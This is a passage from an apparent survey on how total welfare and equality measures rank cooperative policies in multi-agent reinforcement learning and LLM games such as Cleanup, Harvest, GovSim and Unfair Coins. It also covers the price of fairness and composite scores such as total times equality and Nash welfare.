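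The Prisoner's Dilemma follows the same pattern. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five commercial language models play 10,000 games of ten rounds, each against a copy of itself. In the basic version, each player is penalized 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, while a lone defector is penalized 0 and the other player 10. The joint penalty is therefore 12 when both defect, 10 when only one does and 4 when both cooperate. The gap between the players is 10 when only one defects but 0 in both other cases, so equality alone would have been a poor measure of cooperation. Total welfare was a good measure in this experiment, since joint welfare and joint cooperation had a rank correlation of 0.985.

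### Seven training methods compared

Li and colleagues used the public goods game to test Altruistic Gradient Adjustment (AgA), a method that changes the direction in which agents adjust their parameters as they learn. Let g_c be the collective gradient, which gives the effect of each parameter on the group's result, and let g contain the effect of each agent's parameters on that agent's own result. Ordinary individual learning follows g, and ordinary collective learning follows g_c. AgA follows

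g_c + λ(g + ∇(½‖g_c‖²))

The term g accounts for the agents' own interests, and the last term for how the collective gradient changes nearby. The size of λ is fixed in advance, but the method chooses its sign at every step so that the adjustment pulls learning towards stable solutions of the collective problem and away from unstable ones. Each step of AgA takes 2.74 times as long as a step of individual learning. AgA made up for this by needing only 1,389 steps, while each of the five methods timed against it needed more than 3,000.

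The table compares AgA with individual and collective learning, the SVO, SL and CGA methods described earlier, and SGA, which also adjusts gradients. It gives averages over 50 runs with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Method | Total welfare | Equality index |
|---|---|---|
| AgA | 2.903 ± 0.023 | 0.960 ± 0.008 |
| Collective | 2.814 ± 0.033 | 0.941 ± 0.014 |
| SL | 2.684 ± 0.049 | 0.940 ± 0.011 |
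| Individual | 2.316 ± 0.039 | 0.923 ± 0.014 |
| SGA | 2.312 ± 0.044 | 0.924 ± 0.013 |
| CGA | 2.306 ± 0.039 | 0.929 ± 0.012 |
| SVO | 2.164 ± 0.026 | 0.930 ± 0.011 |

The top three methods are in the same order on both measures, and the bottom four are in exactly opposite order. Of the 21 possible pairs of methods, the measures agree about 15 and disagree about 6. Kendall's tau, which is the difference between these two counts divided by the number of pairs, is 0.43. (It would be 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.)

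Given the confidence intervals, most of this pattern could be due to chance. If the runs are independent, the only differences in equality too large to be explained by chance are those between AgA and each other method. The bottom four methods differ in equality by at most 0.007, which is well within the error. The differences in total welfare among individual learning, SGA and CGA could also be due to chance, though SVO is clearly below them. The results therefore establish that the measures agree on six pairs of methods, all involving AgA, but do not establish that they rank any pair in opposite orders.

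The equality index cannot fall below 0.8 in this game, so small differences in it matter more than they appear to. A rise from 0.923 to 0.960 removes almost half of the inequality that remained under individual learning. But equality alone is weak evidence of cooperation. SVO's total of 2.164 implies that its two players contributed only 0.33 between them, out of a possible 2, yet it scored slightly higher on equality than the three methods whose players contributed about twice as much.

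In the same results, the first player averaged 1.133 and the second 1.184 under individual learning, which would give an equality index of 0.989. The published 0.923 is lower because it is the average of the indices from each run. Within a run, one player usually contributed more than the other, but chance determined which player that was.

AgA also did well in Harvest and Cleanup, with five agents and three training runs. In Cleanup its average total was 105.15, about 56 per cent above SL's, and in Harvest it beat SVO, the next best method, by 33.55. λ was set to 100 because, of the four values tried, it gave the highest total in both games.

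| Equality index | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| Cleanup | 0.940 | 0.956 | 0.959 | 0.905 |

In Cleanup, equality is also highest at λ = 100, but in Harvest it is highest at λ = 1. The difference in Harvest is only 0.006, which is too small to mean much when the standard deviation between runs at λ = 100 is 0.012. Choosing λ by equality would therefore change the setting in Harvest without making the group measurably fairer.

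It would also be a mistake to treat high equality in these two games as independent support for the high totals. The collective objective that AgA maximised there was not simply the sum of rewards. It was the sum over agents of

rᵢ − α(1 − arctan(Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ / rᵢ))

where α is a constant. With five agents, the arctangents add up to 6.63 if all earn the same and 6.28 if one earns everything, so the objective itself rewards equality. (With two agents and positive rewards, they always add up to π/2, and the term has no effect on distribution.) Some of the agreement between the measures was therefore built into the training. Probably not all of it was, since SL, which the paper describes as adding only social welfare to each agent's reward, reached 0.946 in Cleanup, against 0.841 for individual learning.

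### Language models sharing a fishery

The best-known test of this kind for language models is GovSim, which *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced with models that are now outdated. Five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see what the others caught and discuss it. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the lake collapses. Otherwise the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. The group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, which comes to 120 tons per agent over a 12-month game. If the group takes everything in the first month, the agents average 20 tons each. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

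Piatti and colleagues report survival, average gain per agent, efficiency, equality and the share of catches that exceed the sustainable level. Efficiency is the gain as a percentage of 120, so gain and efficiency always rank the models the same way. The table gives averages over the three scenarios, with five runs each, for 7 of the 13 models in the main comparison.

| Model | Games that lasted 12 months | Months survived | Gain per agent | Equality index |
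|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 | 0.944 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 | 0.936 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 | 0.914 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 | 0.896 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 | 0.914 |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 | 0.910 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 | 0.573 |

GPT-4o is best on every measure. Across all 13 models, months survived and gain rank 70 of the 71 pairs of models without a tie in the same order. The exception is GPT-4-turbo and Claude-3 Opus. Gain and equality rank 57 of 71 pairs in the same order.

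Nearly all of this agreement depends on the five of 13 models that sometimes kept the resource alive. Among the eight that never did, gain and equality agree on 12 pairs and disagree on 10, roughly what chance would produce. Their gains all lie between 20 and 24, while their equality ranges from 0.573 to 0.912. Equality in these groups mostly measures how they divided the fish in the month or two before the collapse.

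In the fishery alone, groups of Llama-2-70B had the highest equality score, a perfect 1, even though they emptied the lake in the first month of every run. GPT-4-turbo survived every time and gained 108.8, but its equality was 0.981. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test, added newer models and also found perfect equality in a group that collapsed. GPT-4o-mini collapsed in the first month and gained 20, while GPT-4-turbo gained the full 120, and both had an equality of 1. GPT-4o-mini's result corresponds exactly to mutual free riding in the public goods game, and GPT-4-turbo's to full contribution.

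Total welfare and equality both fall when one greedy agent joins a group, because it takes more than its share and depletes the stock for everyone. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish for three months, then added a fifth told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. Compared with the standard game, the average gain fell from 66.0 to 34.8, equality from 0.944 to 0.717, and the share of games that lasted 12 months from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent. If all five agents are equally greedy, the stock also runs out, but equality stays high because they all get the same amount.

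The measures can also rise together. In one variant, the researchers gave each agent a hint about what would happen to the resource if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. In the fishery, the hint raised the average gain of 13 of the 14 models tested. Equality rose in ten of those 13 and fell in three, including Llama-2-70B, whose gain more than doubled while its equality dropped from 1 to about 0.82. When Curvo and colleagues repeated the experiment, the hint raised GPT-4o-mini's gain from 20 to 120 and left its equality at 1.

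### Later versions of the fishery

Bharadwaj and colleagues rebuilt the fishery for agents that learn by trial and error. The table gives their results for groups of five, averaged over five training runs. Friend-Q is an older method in which each agent assumes that the others will act in its favour. "Exploration" is how often agents tried random actions during training. With shared exploration, all of them tried the same random action at the same time.

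| Learning method | Months survived | Catch per agent | Equality index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 12 | 120 | 1.00 |
| Team reward, 10% exploration | 12 | 113 | 0.70 |
| Kant-Q, independent exploration | 5.4 | 50 | 0.95 |
| Own reward | 1 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Friend-Q | 1 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Team reward, 50% exploration | 12 | 2 | 0.84 |

Catch and equality rank the methods in the same order, except for the team-reward method in the second row. Agents with a team reward learn how much the group should catch but have no reason to care who catches it, so they came within 6 per cent of the best possible catch but had the lowest equality in the table.

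When the agents ask for more fish than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish one ton at a time, each to a randomly chosen agent that still wants more. Distributing 100 tons among five agents this way gives an expected index of about 0.90, so the 0.90 for agents that learned from their own reward is not evidence of their attitude to sharing.

The last row shows that agents can also score high on survival with a very low catch. Those agents kept the lake alive for a year by hardly fishing, and caught a tenth of what the others caught by destroying it in a month. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) measures both survival and efficiency, which would reveal such a case. But its efficiency measure has no upper limit within a round, and a value above 1 means that the agents are overfishing, so a higher score is not always better.

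Even together, survival and total catch don't show how the catch is divided among the agents. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports only these two measures for a version of GovSim in which the agents cannot talk to one another. If one of five agents took 50 tons every month and the others took nothing, the group would survive all 12 months with a total of 600 tons, just as it would if each took 10. The equality index would be 0.2 in the first case and 1 in the second.

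Such a division is a real possibility in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), where one agent has the formal right to take everything left in the pool. The original GovSim gave all agents the same rights, so any inequality had to come from their choices. When rights are unequal, a high total is even weaker evidence that everyone shared in it.

When resources are scarce, dividing them equally can leave fewer survivors than dividing them unequally, even among agents with equal rights. Suppose five agents each need 10 tons of fish a month to survive and the lake can supply only 40. An equal division gives each agent 8 tons, which is too little. Giving 10 tons to each of four agents keeps those four alive, with the same total and an equality index of 0.8. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) examines this situation with language models that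 can propose and vote on laws for their fishery. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the rate at which all five agents survived by 22.5 percentage points. When the harvest could not support all five, this advantage disappeared. The agents drafted laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but voted those laws down.

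## Why total welfare and equality rank policies differently

Total welfare and equality often rank policies in opposite order. In some games, this happens because a group has to accept a smaller total to divide its payoffs more evenly, and in one game the total falls by as much as 44 per cent. This is the usual explanation, but it doesn't always hold, since several groups of trained agents have earned more than their rivals and also shared their payoffs more evenly.

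### What the trade-off requires

Equality and total welfare can rise together even on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which no agent can gain unless another loses. Helping the worst-off agent there means taking something from another agent, but the total rises if the worst-off agent gains more than the others lose. Suppose two agents have three outcomes on the frontier, with payoffs of 10 and 1, 8 and 6, and 6.5 each. In the move from the first to the second, one agent loses 2 and the other gains 5, so the total rises from 11 to 14 and the equality index from 0.59 to 0.93. Only the move from the second to the third involves a trade-off between the two measures, raising the index to 1 but lowering the total to 13.

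So the argument needs the stronger premise that the group already has the highest total any policy could give it. No change can then raise the total, whatever it does to equality.

It also needs every policy with that highest total to be unequal. This condition fails if agents can pass payoff to one another without loss. In Harvest, for example, letting a hungrier neighbour have an apple doesn't lower the group's total. In *Equality and Efficiency* (1975), the economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket. How much equality reduces total welfare depends on how much payoff is lost in transfers, which varies a great deal from game to game.

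Trained agents are often far from the Pareto frontier. Their learning may have stopped early or got stuck, or they may be unable to keep to an arrangement that would be better for all of them. Some other policy would then help at least one agent without hurting any, and total welfare and equality can rise together.

### The price of fairness

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis gave the cost of equality a name and a definition in *The Price of Fairness* (2011). It is the share of the highest possible total that a group gives up by adopting a fair outcome:

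Price of fairness = (highest total − total under the fair outcome) / highest total

They considered two kinds of fair outcome. Max-min fairness gives the worst-off player as much as possible. An outcome is proportionally fair if, for every alternative, the players' percentage gains and losses from switching to it add up to zero or less. When players can also choose between outcomes by lottery, the proportionally fair outcome is the one with the largest product of payoffs.

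If n players could each reach the same maximum payoff, no payoff is negative and lotteries are allowed, the price of max-min fairness is at most 1 − 4n/(n + 1)². This limit is 11 per cent for two players, 36 per cent for four and 67 per cent for ten. It rises with group size because more players may have to give something up for the one who is hardest to help. For proportional fairness under the same conditions, the limit is 1 − (2√n − 1)/n, or 25 per cent for four players. According to *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025), this limit is exact when n is a square number.

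These are worst cases, and most games of this kind will have a lower price of fairness. But the price can be higher when the players' maximum payoffs differ, and *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) derives separate limits for that case.

### Unfair Coins

*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* includes a two-agent game that has unequal players and is simple enough to solve by hand. One agent is green and the other is red, and coins appear in both colours. An agent earns 1 for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, that other agent loses 2. In the original coin game, the two colours were equally common, so if each agent took only its own colour, they reached the highest total payoff and received equal shares. Kim and Sycara instead made 15 of every 16 coins green.

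Assume that one of the two agents takes each coin. A coin adds 1 to the total if the agent of the same colour takes it, and subtracts 1 if the other agent does. The total is therefore highest, at 1 per coin, when each agent takes only coins of its own colour. The green agent then averages 0.9375 per coin and the red agent 0.0625, which gives an equality index of 0.5625.

Green has to let red take some green coins to equalize their payoffs. For each coin red takes, green loses 3 (the 1 it would have earned plus the penalty of 2), while red gains only 1. Two thirds of what green gives up is therefore lost to both. Each coin narrows the gap by 4 and lowers the total by 2, so closing the initial gap of 0.875 lowers the total by 0.4375. Payoffs become equal when red takes 7/30 of the green coins.

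| Who takes the coins | Green | Red | Total | Equality index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes its own colour | 0.9375 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.5625 |
| Red also takes 2/15 of the green coins | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Red also takes 7/30 of the green coins | 0.2813 | 0.2813 | 0.5625 | 1 |
| Each takes half the coins of both colours | −0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0 | undefined |

The third row is the max-min outcome, with a price of fairness of 44 per cent. The second row has the largest product of payoffs, so it is the proportionally fair outcome, with a price of fairness of 25 per cent. Total welfare and equality rank the policies in the first three rows in opposite order, and better training would not change this.

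If a share p of the coins is green, requiring equal payoffs lowers the maximum total welfare by a fraction p − ½. This loss is zero when the colours are equally common and approaches one half when nearly all the coins are green. The 44 per cent loss in this game is far above the 11 per cent limit for two players with equal maximum payoffs. That limit does not apply here because, as long as neither agent's payoff goes below zero, green can earn up to 0.96 per coin and red only 0.375.

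Levelling down would reduce the total even more. If green left coins uncollected until it earned no more than red, and nobody else took them, the total would fall to 0.125.

The fourth row lies inside the frontier, so the group can gain in both total welfare and equality. Two selfish agents that race for every coin and win equally often earn a combined total of zero, because every coin taken by the wrong agent cancels one taken by the right agent.

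### Two travellers who can help each other

Equality reduced total welfare much less in a game that Shedlezki and Agmon (2026) describe in *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs*. Two agents cross a map, each from its own start to its own destination. Places along the way delay them, as a locked gate might, and at many of these the delay is shorter if both agents are there together. In most of the experiments, the shared delay was a tenth as long on average. Each agent's only goal is to arrive early, so it will leave its companion as soon as going alone is quicker.

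Shedlezki and Agmon therefore look only at pairs of routes that neither agent would abandon if the other kept to its route. They prove that at least one such pair always exists and give a fast method for finding all those worth considering. If there are several, the agents must pick one or draw lots. A utilitarian choice minimises total travel time, while an egalitarian choice maximises the smaller of the two agents' savings compared with travelling alone.

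When 70 per cent of places rewarded cooperation, agents took on average 42.4 per cent of their solo travel time under the utilitarian choice and 42.9 per cent under the egalitarian one. The difference was less than one percentage point in every setting tested. In the 70 per cent case, the egalitarian choice lost about 0.8 per cent of the time saved, a measure closer to the price of fairness.

The extra time looks larger as a share of total travel time, because cooperation had made the journeys so short. The egalitarian choice took 1.3 per cent longer at the same density and up to 3 per cent longer in other settings. These averages include many scenarios with only one stable pair of routes, where the two choices are always the same. In scenarios with more than one stable pair, the egalitarian choice took up to 7 per cent longer, with the largest increase on short journeys.

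Even 7 per cent is much smaller than the 44 per cent in Unfair Coins. A meeting point that saves time for one agent usually saves time for the other. In Unfair Coins, however, red could gain from green's coins only by harming green far more than red gained.

The study also shows how capable agents can end up inside the frontier. In one example, the direct shared route would get both agents to their destinations sooner, but one of them would be tempted to leave partway. They take a detour together to avoid that temptation, so both lose time, and the loss isn't caused by equality or a lack of skill.

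### Who does the cleaning

Cleanup seems to have a built-in conflict between total welfare and equality, because agents earn nothing while they clean. Suppose two of four agents clean for the whole episode while the other two eat 50 apples each. Total welfare is 100 and the equality index is 0.5.

But the agents could swap jobs halfway through. Each would then eat 25 apples, and the index would be 1. The only loss would be the time they spend walking between the water and the orchard. If that took up 5 per cent of the episode, the total would fall to about 95. Somebody has to be cleaning at any given moment, but it doesn't have to be the same agent for the whole episode. In Gallego's version of the game, policies in which the agents took turns reduced the total by only about 1 per cent.

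A fixed division of labor is easier to learn by trial and error, because each agent has to learn only one job. Agents trained on total welfare also have no incentive to abandon it, because sharing the apples more evenly would not change their reward.

Later work has found equal policies with high totals in Cleanup, but early experiments with the training methods of 2018 did not, which made inequality seem unavoidable. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups of five in which each agent's reward was its own plus a fraction of everyone else's. Of the many settings they tried, a fraction of 0.85 gave the highest totals. No group with a total above 20 in Cleanup had a positive payoff for every agent.

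### Seven methods in three games

Kim and Sycara tested whether agents could learn such policies even when their starting positions made this harder. They fixed where each of four agents started. In Cleanup, two started beside the waste and two near the apples. In Harvest, two started near the apples and two further away. An efficient group would then tend to let each agent do whatever was closest.

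The FCGrad method computes two directions in which an agent could adjust its policy, one that would raise the agent's own expected payoff and one that would raise the group's average. If the two do not conflict, the method follows a weighted sum of them. If they do, it follows the first direction when the agent earns less than the group average and the second when the agent earns more. In both cases, it first removes the part of the chosen direction that would reduce the other payoff.

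The table gives the average Gini coefficient over four training runs. "Inequity aversion" subtracts a penalty from an agent's reward when others earn more or less than it does. "Weighted sum" is FCGrad without its treatment of conflicts. PCGrad and AgA are the gradient methods described earlier.

| Method | Unfair Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's average payoff | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
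| Own payoff | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| Weighted sum | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| PCGrad | 0.039 | 0.469 | 0.101 |
| AgA | 0.238 | 0.331 | 0.123 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

In Unfair Coins, agents trained on the group's average payoff learned to take coins of their own colour, and their coefficient of 0.474 is close to the 0.4375 that this implies. Among agents trained on their own payoffs, red earned more than green, although green had 15 times as many coins of its own colour. Their coefficient is above the usual maximum for two agents because a payoff was negative. The authors suggest that green's frequent penalties held back its learning. A simpler reason, suggested by the fourth row of the coin table, is that green would earn less than red even if the two were equally skilled, since nearly every coin red takes penalises green.

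FCGrad brought the two payoffs almost level, but no policy with equal payoffs can earn more than 0.5625 per coin. This limit is somewhat hard to reconcile with the paper's theory, which proves, under certain assumptions, that the method never lowers an agent's own expected payoff or the group's, and that the two eventually become equal. Agents that had already reached the highest total in Unfair Coins could not equalize their payoffs without lowering that total, so both guarantees can hold in this game only if the agents approach equality from well inside the frontier. The proof of convergence also assumes that conflicts keep recurring, which the paper acknowledges may not hold in practice.

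In Cleanup, by contrast, FCGrad greatly reduced inequality with little or no loss in average payoff. Its average payoff was comparable to that of the agents trained directly on the average, while its Gini coefficient was 0.223 against their 0.558. Most of this improvement did not depend on the treatment of conflicts, since the simple weighted sum already lowered the coefficient to 0.266. Giving each agent some stake in its own apples seems to have mattered most.

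Agents trained on their own payoffs failed to learn Cleanup, and so did inequity-averse agents. Yet their coefficients, 0.522 and 0.536 respectively, are close to the 0.558 of the group that learned it well.

In Harvest, FCGrad had a higher average payoff than every other method, including training on the average payoff itself, and its Gini coefficient was about half that of training on the average. The agents trained on the average therefore had not learned the policy with the highest total payoff. The paper shows the payoffs only as curves from four runs, so the size of FCGrad's advantage is uncertain.

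In Harvest, the inequity-averse agents had the lowest Gini coefficient, 0.087, but were among the poorest. AgA earned more, with a coefficient of 0.123, and FCGrad earned the most of the three, with a coefficient of 0.093. The inequity penalty is zero whenever all the agents earn the same, whether that is 10 apples or 100, so agents can strip the trees and still avoid it if they all do so at the same speed.

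A dislike of inequality does not always lower total welfare. Jaques and colleagues compared the totals earned by their selfish agents with those Hughes and colleagues had reported for inequity-averse agents. In Cleanup, the selfish agents earned 89 and the inequity-averse agents 275. In Harvest, the totals were 485 and 750. These 2018 results show that agents rewarded partly for fairness can earn a larger total than selfish ones.

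Hughes and colleagues think the penalty works as an early warning. The damage from overharvesting comes late, so agents struggle to connect it with their earlier actions, but a gap between their rewards appears at once. When the researchers delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared. They also found that the two halves of the penalty helped in different games. Disliking being ahead helped in Cleanup if enough agents had this dislike, while disliking being behind helped in Harvest, where a single such agent could restrain the other four by fining them.

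But each fine reduced the group's total reward by as much as 51 apples would add, so although the agents ate more apples than selfish ones did, they lost much of the gain to fines. This loss came from how the agents enforced restraint, and a group that could share without fines would avoid it.

### When fairness tripled the total

The most striking evidence against a general trade-off comes from *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, in which Yao-hua Franck Xu and colleagues trained groups of seven agents in Cleanup. One group learned to maximise total welfare, and the other proportional fairness, which is the sum of the logarithms of the agents' expected payoffs. All seven agents in each group shared that group's goal, and both groups learned with the same standard algorithm. The researchers limited episodes to 100 steps so that starting positions would matter.

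By the end of training, the group with the fair goal ate about 120 apples per episode, spread roughly evenly over all seven agents. The group trained on the total ate about 40, with a Gini coefficient near 0.8. Only two of its agents had learned to harvest, and the rest cleaned or did nothing.

If those two ate everything, a coefficient of 0.8 implies that one ate about 32 apples and the other 8. An even split of 120 apples among seven agents gives each about 17. The best-fed agent was therefore probably better off in the poor, unequal group, while the other six were worse off.

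The logarithm in the fair goal explains much of the difference. When agents learn from the total, an apple counts the same whoever eats it. Under the fair goal, the training rule divides each agent's gains by what that agent currently expects to earn, so one more apple for an agent that expects 2 counts ten times as much as one for an agent that expects 20. Training therefore strongly encourages agents that have not yet learned to eat to start, and it gives less weight to the rewards of agents that already eat a lot, which would otherwise dominate.

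Xu and colleagues attribute the first group's failure to this kind of noise. An agent trained on the total receives a reward whenever any agent eats, regardless of its own actions. If it is standing idle when a neighbour eats an apple, it may learn that standing idle is rewarded. Hughes and colleagues had already cited this "lazy agent" problem as a reason not to train on the group's reward, and noted that such misleading rewards become a bigger problem as the number of agents grows.

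### A property of the goal or a failure of learning?

The paper concludes that the fair goal enables sustainable cooperation and that a utilitarian goal does not, particularly in mixed groups. This conclusion treats two results with different causes as one.

The goal itself can't explain the low total, because another policy in the same game gathered 120 apples, three times the total welfare of the policy the agents found. Agents that pursued the total competently would have chosen that policy or a better one. The particular algorithm failed to find one in the training it was given, and the paper suggests trying more recent algorithms on the utilitarian goal.

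It is harder to tell whether the inequality came from the goal or the training. Maximising the total permits any division that doesn't reduce it, so even perfect training could have produced a group in which a few agents ate everything. But the goal didn't require such a group. According to the paper, seven agents put so little pressure on the apples that supply and demand were never far out of balance. With plenty of apples available, five agents that never harvest lower the total.

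Another experiment in the same paper supports the idea that learning was the problem. The researchers varied how much weight each agent gave to the others' payoffs in the fair goal. The agents did worst on both total welfare and equality at full weight, even though all seven were then pursuing exactly the same objective. A weight of 0.7 gave the highest total. If agents can fall short of a fair goal because they all share it, the utilitarian goal can't be the only source of the problem.

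A direct test would be to keep training the agents that learned to gather 120 apples, this time on the total alone. If they went on sharing, the inequality in the first group would have been an accident of how that group learned. If they settled into fixed roles and the total rose well above 120, Cleanup would have a real trade-off between total and equality that the earlier training was too weak to reveal.

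The answer matters more for choosing a measure than for choosing a training method. Whatever the explanation, these results give someone who wants as many apples as possible good reason to train with the fair goal. But that person should still judge the outcome by the number of apples. The experiment gives no reason to think total welfare was the wrong measure, since total welfare and equality ranked the two groups in the same order.

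Scarcer fruit could change the result. If the trees bore only enough fruit to keep two agents busy, sending seven to harvest would waste effort that could go into cleaning. The paper suggests repeating the experiment with more agents and slower regrowth.

### The agent that never learned

In Harvest, a failure of learning can instead raise the total. Jaques and colleagues found in 2018 that one of their five agents sometimes failed to learn to collect apples. The group's total was then very high because one fewer agent was depleting the trees.

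Suppose that five active agents overharvest and end up with 60 apples each, for a total of 300. If one stays idle, the stock might last long enough for the other four to eat 150 each. The total doubles to 600, and the equality index falls from 1 to 0.8. The higher total doesn't require inequality, although a comparison of only these two groups might suggest that it does. The trees can evidently supply 600 apples, so five agents that each held back a little could eat 120 each, with an index of 1. The total rose because of restraint, which in this case came entirely from an idle agent that hadn't learned anything.

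Jaques and colleagues regarded this as a spurious solution. Following Hughes and colleagues, they left out every Harvest training run in which an agent had failed to learn to collect apples. In an appendix, they also tried weighting the total by equality. Leaving the runs out is defensible if the aim is to measure how well agents cooperate once they have learned the game, but it disadvantages any method that often produces idle agents, because it removes that method's highest totals.

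Leaving out a run is harder to defend if the aim is to predict what a training method will produce. The researchers ran each method only five times, so omitting one run removes a fifth of the evidence. If a method leaves one agent idle in a fifth of its runs, the average of the other runs leaves out an outcome that its users will get a fifth of the time.

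## Single scores that combine total and distribution

A researcher who wants to pick the best of a hundred training settings needs a single number for each, and often gets it by combining total welfare with a measure of distribution. Any such score determines how much a gain in one offsets a loss in the other, even if the researcher didn't choose that tradeoff deliberately.

### What a score should do

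Economists judge these scores by a short list of requirements:

- The score rises when one agent earns more and none earns less.
- The score rises when a richer agent passes some payoff to a poorer one, as long as the two do not change places. (Economists call this the Pigou–Dalton principle.)
- It makes no difference which agent earned which payoff.
- A change in the units of reward leaves the ranking of policies as it was.

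The weak form of the requirement about units covers multiplying every agent's rewards by the same number, and the strong form lets each agent's rewards have their own multiplier. A score that meets the strong form avoids the main objection to the sum.

The table assumes that all payoffs are positive. Every score in it ignores the agents' names.

| Score | Rises when one gains and none loses | Rises with a transfer to a poorer agent | Unaffected by a common multiplier | Unaffected by separate multipliers |
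|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | yes | no | yes | no |
| Equality index | not always | yes | yes | no |
| Total × equality | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Geometric mean | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Minimum payoff | not always | not always | yes | no |
| Total plus weighted equality | not always | yes | no | no |

The three policies from the opening example differ in both total and distribution. Policy A gives its four agents 10 each, B gives them 30, 20, 10 and 0, and C gives them 15, 15, 10 and 10.

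| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Total × equality | 40 | 35 | 45 |
| Geometric mean | 10 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Minimum payoff | 10 | 0 | 10 |

### Total times equality

Multiplying the total by the equality index looks arbitrary, but the result has a simple meaning. Suppose we draw two agents at random, with replacement, and write down the payoff of the poorer one. The lower of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them. Over many draws, the poorer agent's payoff therefore averages the mean payoff minus half the average gap. Half the average gap equals the mean times the Gini coefficient, so

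Expected payoff of the poorer agent = mean payoff × (1 − Gini) = mean payoff × equality index

For policy B this is 15 × 0.583 = 8.75, which is its score of 35 divided by the four agents.

Sorting the payoffs shows how the score treats each agent. With four agents, it equals (7x₁ + 5x₂ + 3x₃ + x₄)/4, where x₁ is the lowest payoff and x₄ the highest. An extra unit for the poorest agent counts seven times as much as one for the richest. With N agents the ratio is 2N − 1, so the same formula is more egalitarian in larger groups. Since every weight is positive, any gain raises the score. (If the Gini coefficient has N − 1 in its denominator, the richest agent's weight is zero, and its gains count for nothing.)

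The score also works when payoffs are negative if the researcher computes it from the sorted payoffs, because the division by the total then cancels out. For example, two agents with payoffs of 5 and −5 score −5, although their equality index is undefined.

The best-known use of this score is in *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), which trained a planner to set income-tax rates in a simulated economy. Four or ten agents gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses, and the planner returned the tax revenue to them in equal shares. In one set of experiments, the planner maximised equality times productivity. In another, it maximised the agents' average utility, with more weight on those with low incomes before tax.

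The learned taxes beat every alternative on both scores. With four agents on the main map, they scored 12 per cent higher than a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez on equality times productivity, and 8 per cent higher on weighted utility. Both scores favour the poor, but they often ranked the alternatives differently. The Saez formula always had higher weighted utility than a simplified version of the US federal schedule, while the federal schedule often had higher equality times productivity, especially with ten agents.

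The product in this case measures only money, but the agents' utility also falls as they work more. A tax schedule that made everyone work much longer for slightly more income could raise the score while leaving every agent worse off. Requiring a score to count gains is therefore useful only to the extent that its payoffs reflect what the agents care about.

An earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2020), reports that the planner raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent compared with an economy without taxes. The product of the two therefore rose by about 31 per cent. With the same gain in equality, productivity could have fallen by up to 32 per cent before the product dropped below its level without taxes. Few readers would guess that the score allows so large a loss, and some would think it too large.

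### Nash welfare and the choice of zero

Nash welfare is the product of the agents' payoffs, or their geometric mean, which gives the same ranking. It is named after John Nash, who used the product in a 1950 theory of bargaining. A one per cent gain raises Nash welfare by the same amount whichever agent receives it, so one unit for an agent that earns 10 raises it as much as two units for an agent that earns 20.

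The product is the only score in the table that passes the strong test of units. Tripling one agent's rewards triples the product for every policy, so the ranking stays the same.

But the geometric mean depends on which payoff counts as zero. Policy B scores 0 because one agent earns nothing, and it would still score 0 if the other three earned a million each. If two agents have negative payoffs, the product is positive but meaningless. Researchers often avoid these problems by adding a constant to every payoff, but this can change the ranking. In the example, adding 100 to each payoff gives geometric means of 110 for A, 114.5 for B and 112.5 for C, so B moves from last place to first.

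Constants far smaller than 100 also change the ranking. B overtakes A once the constant exceeds 2.8 and overtakes C once it exceeds 11.7. As the constant grows, the differences between agents shrink relative to their payoffs, and the ranking approaches the ranking by total welfare. A researcher who picks a constant to avoid an error message is therefore also choosing how much weight the score gives to equality.

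Nash's original formula, given in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), subtracts from each player's payoff what that player would get if bargaining failed. Adding a constant to a player's rewards raises both numbers equally, so it doesn't change the score. In Cleanup or Harvest, the payoffs of agents trained only on their own rewards could serve as this baseline. The score would then measure gains from cooperation, but it would be meaningless if any agent did worse than the baseline.

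### From the total to the minimum

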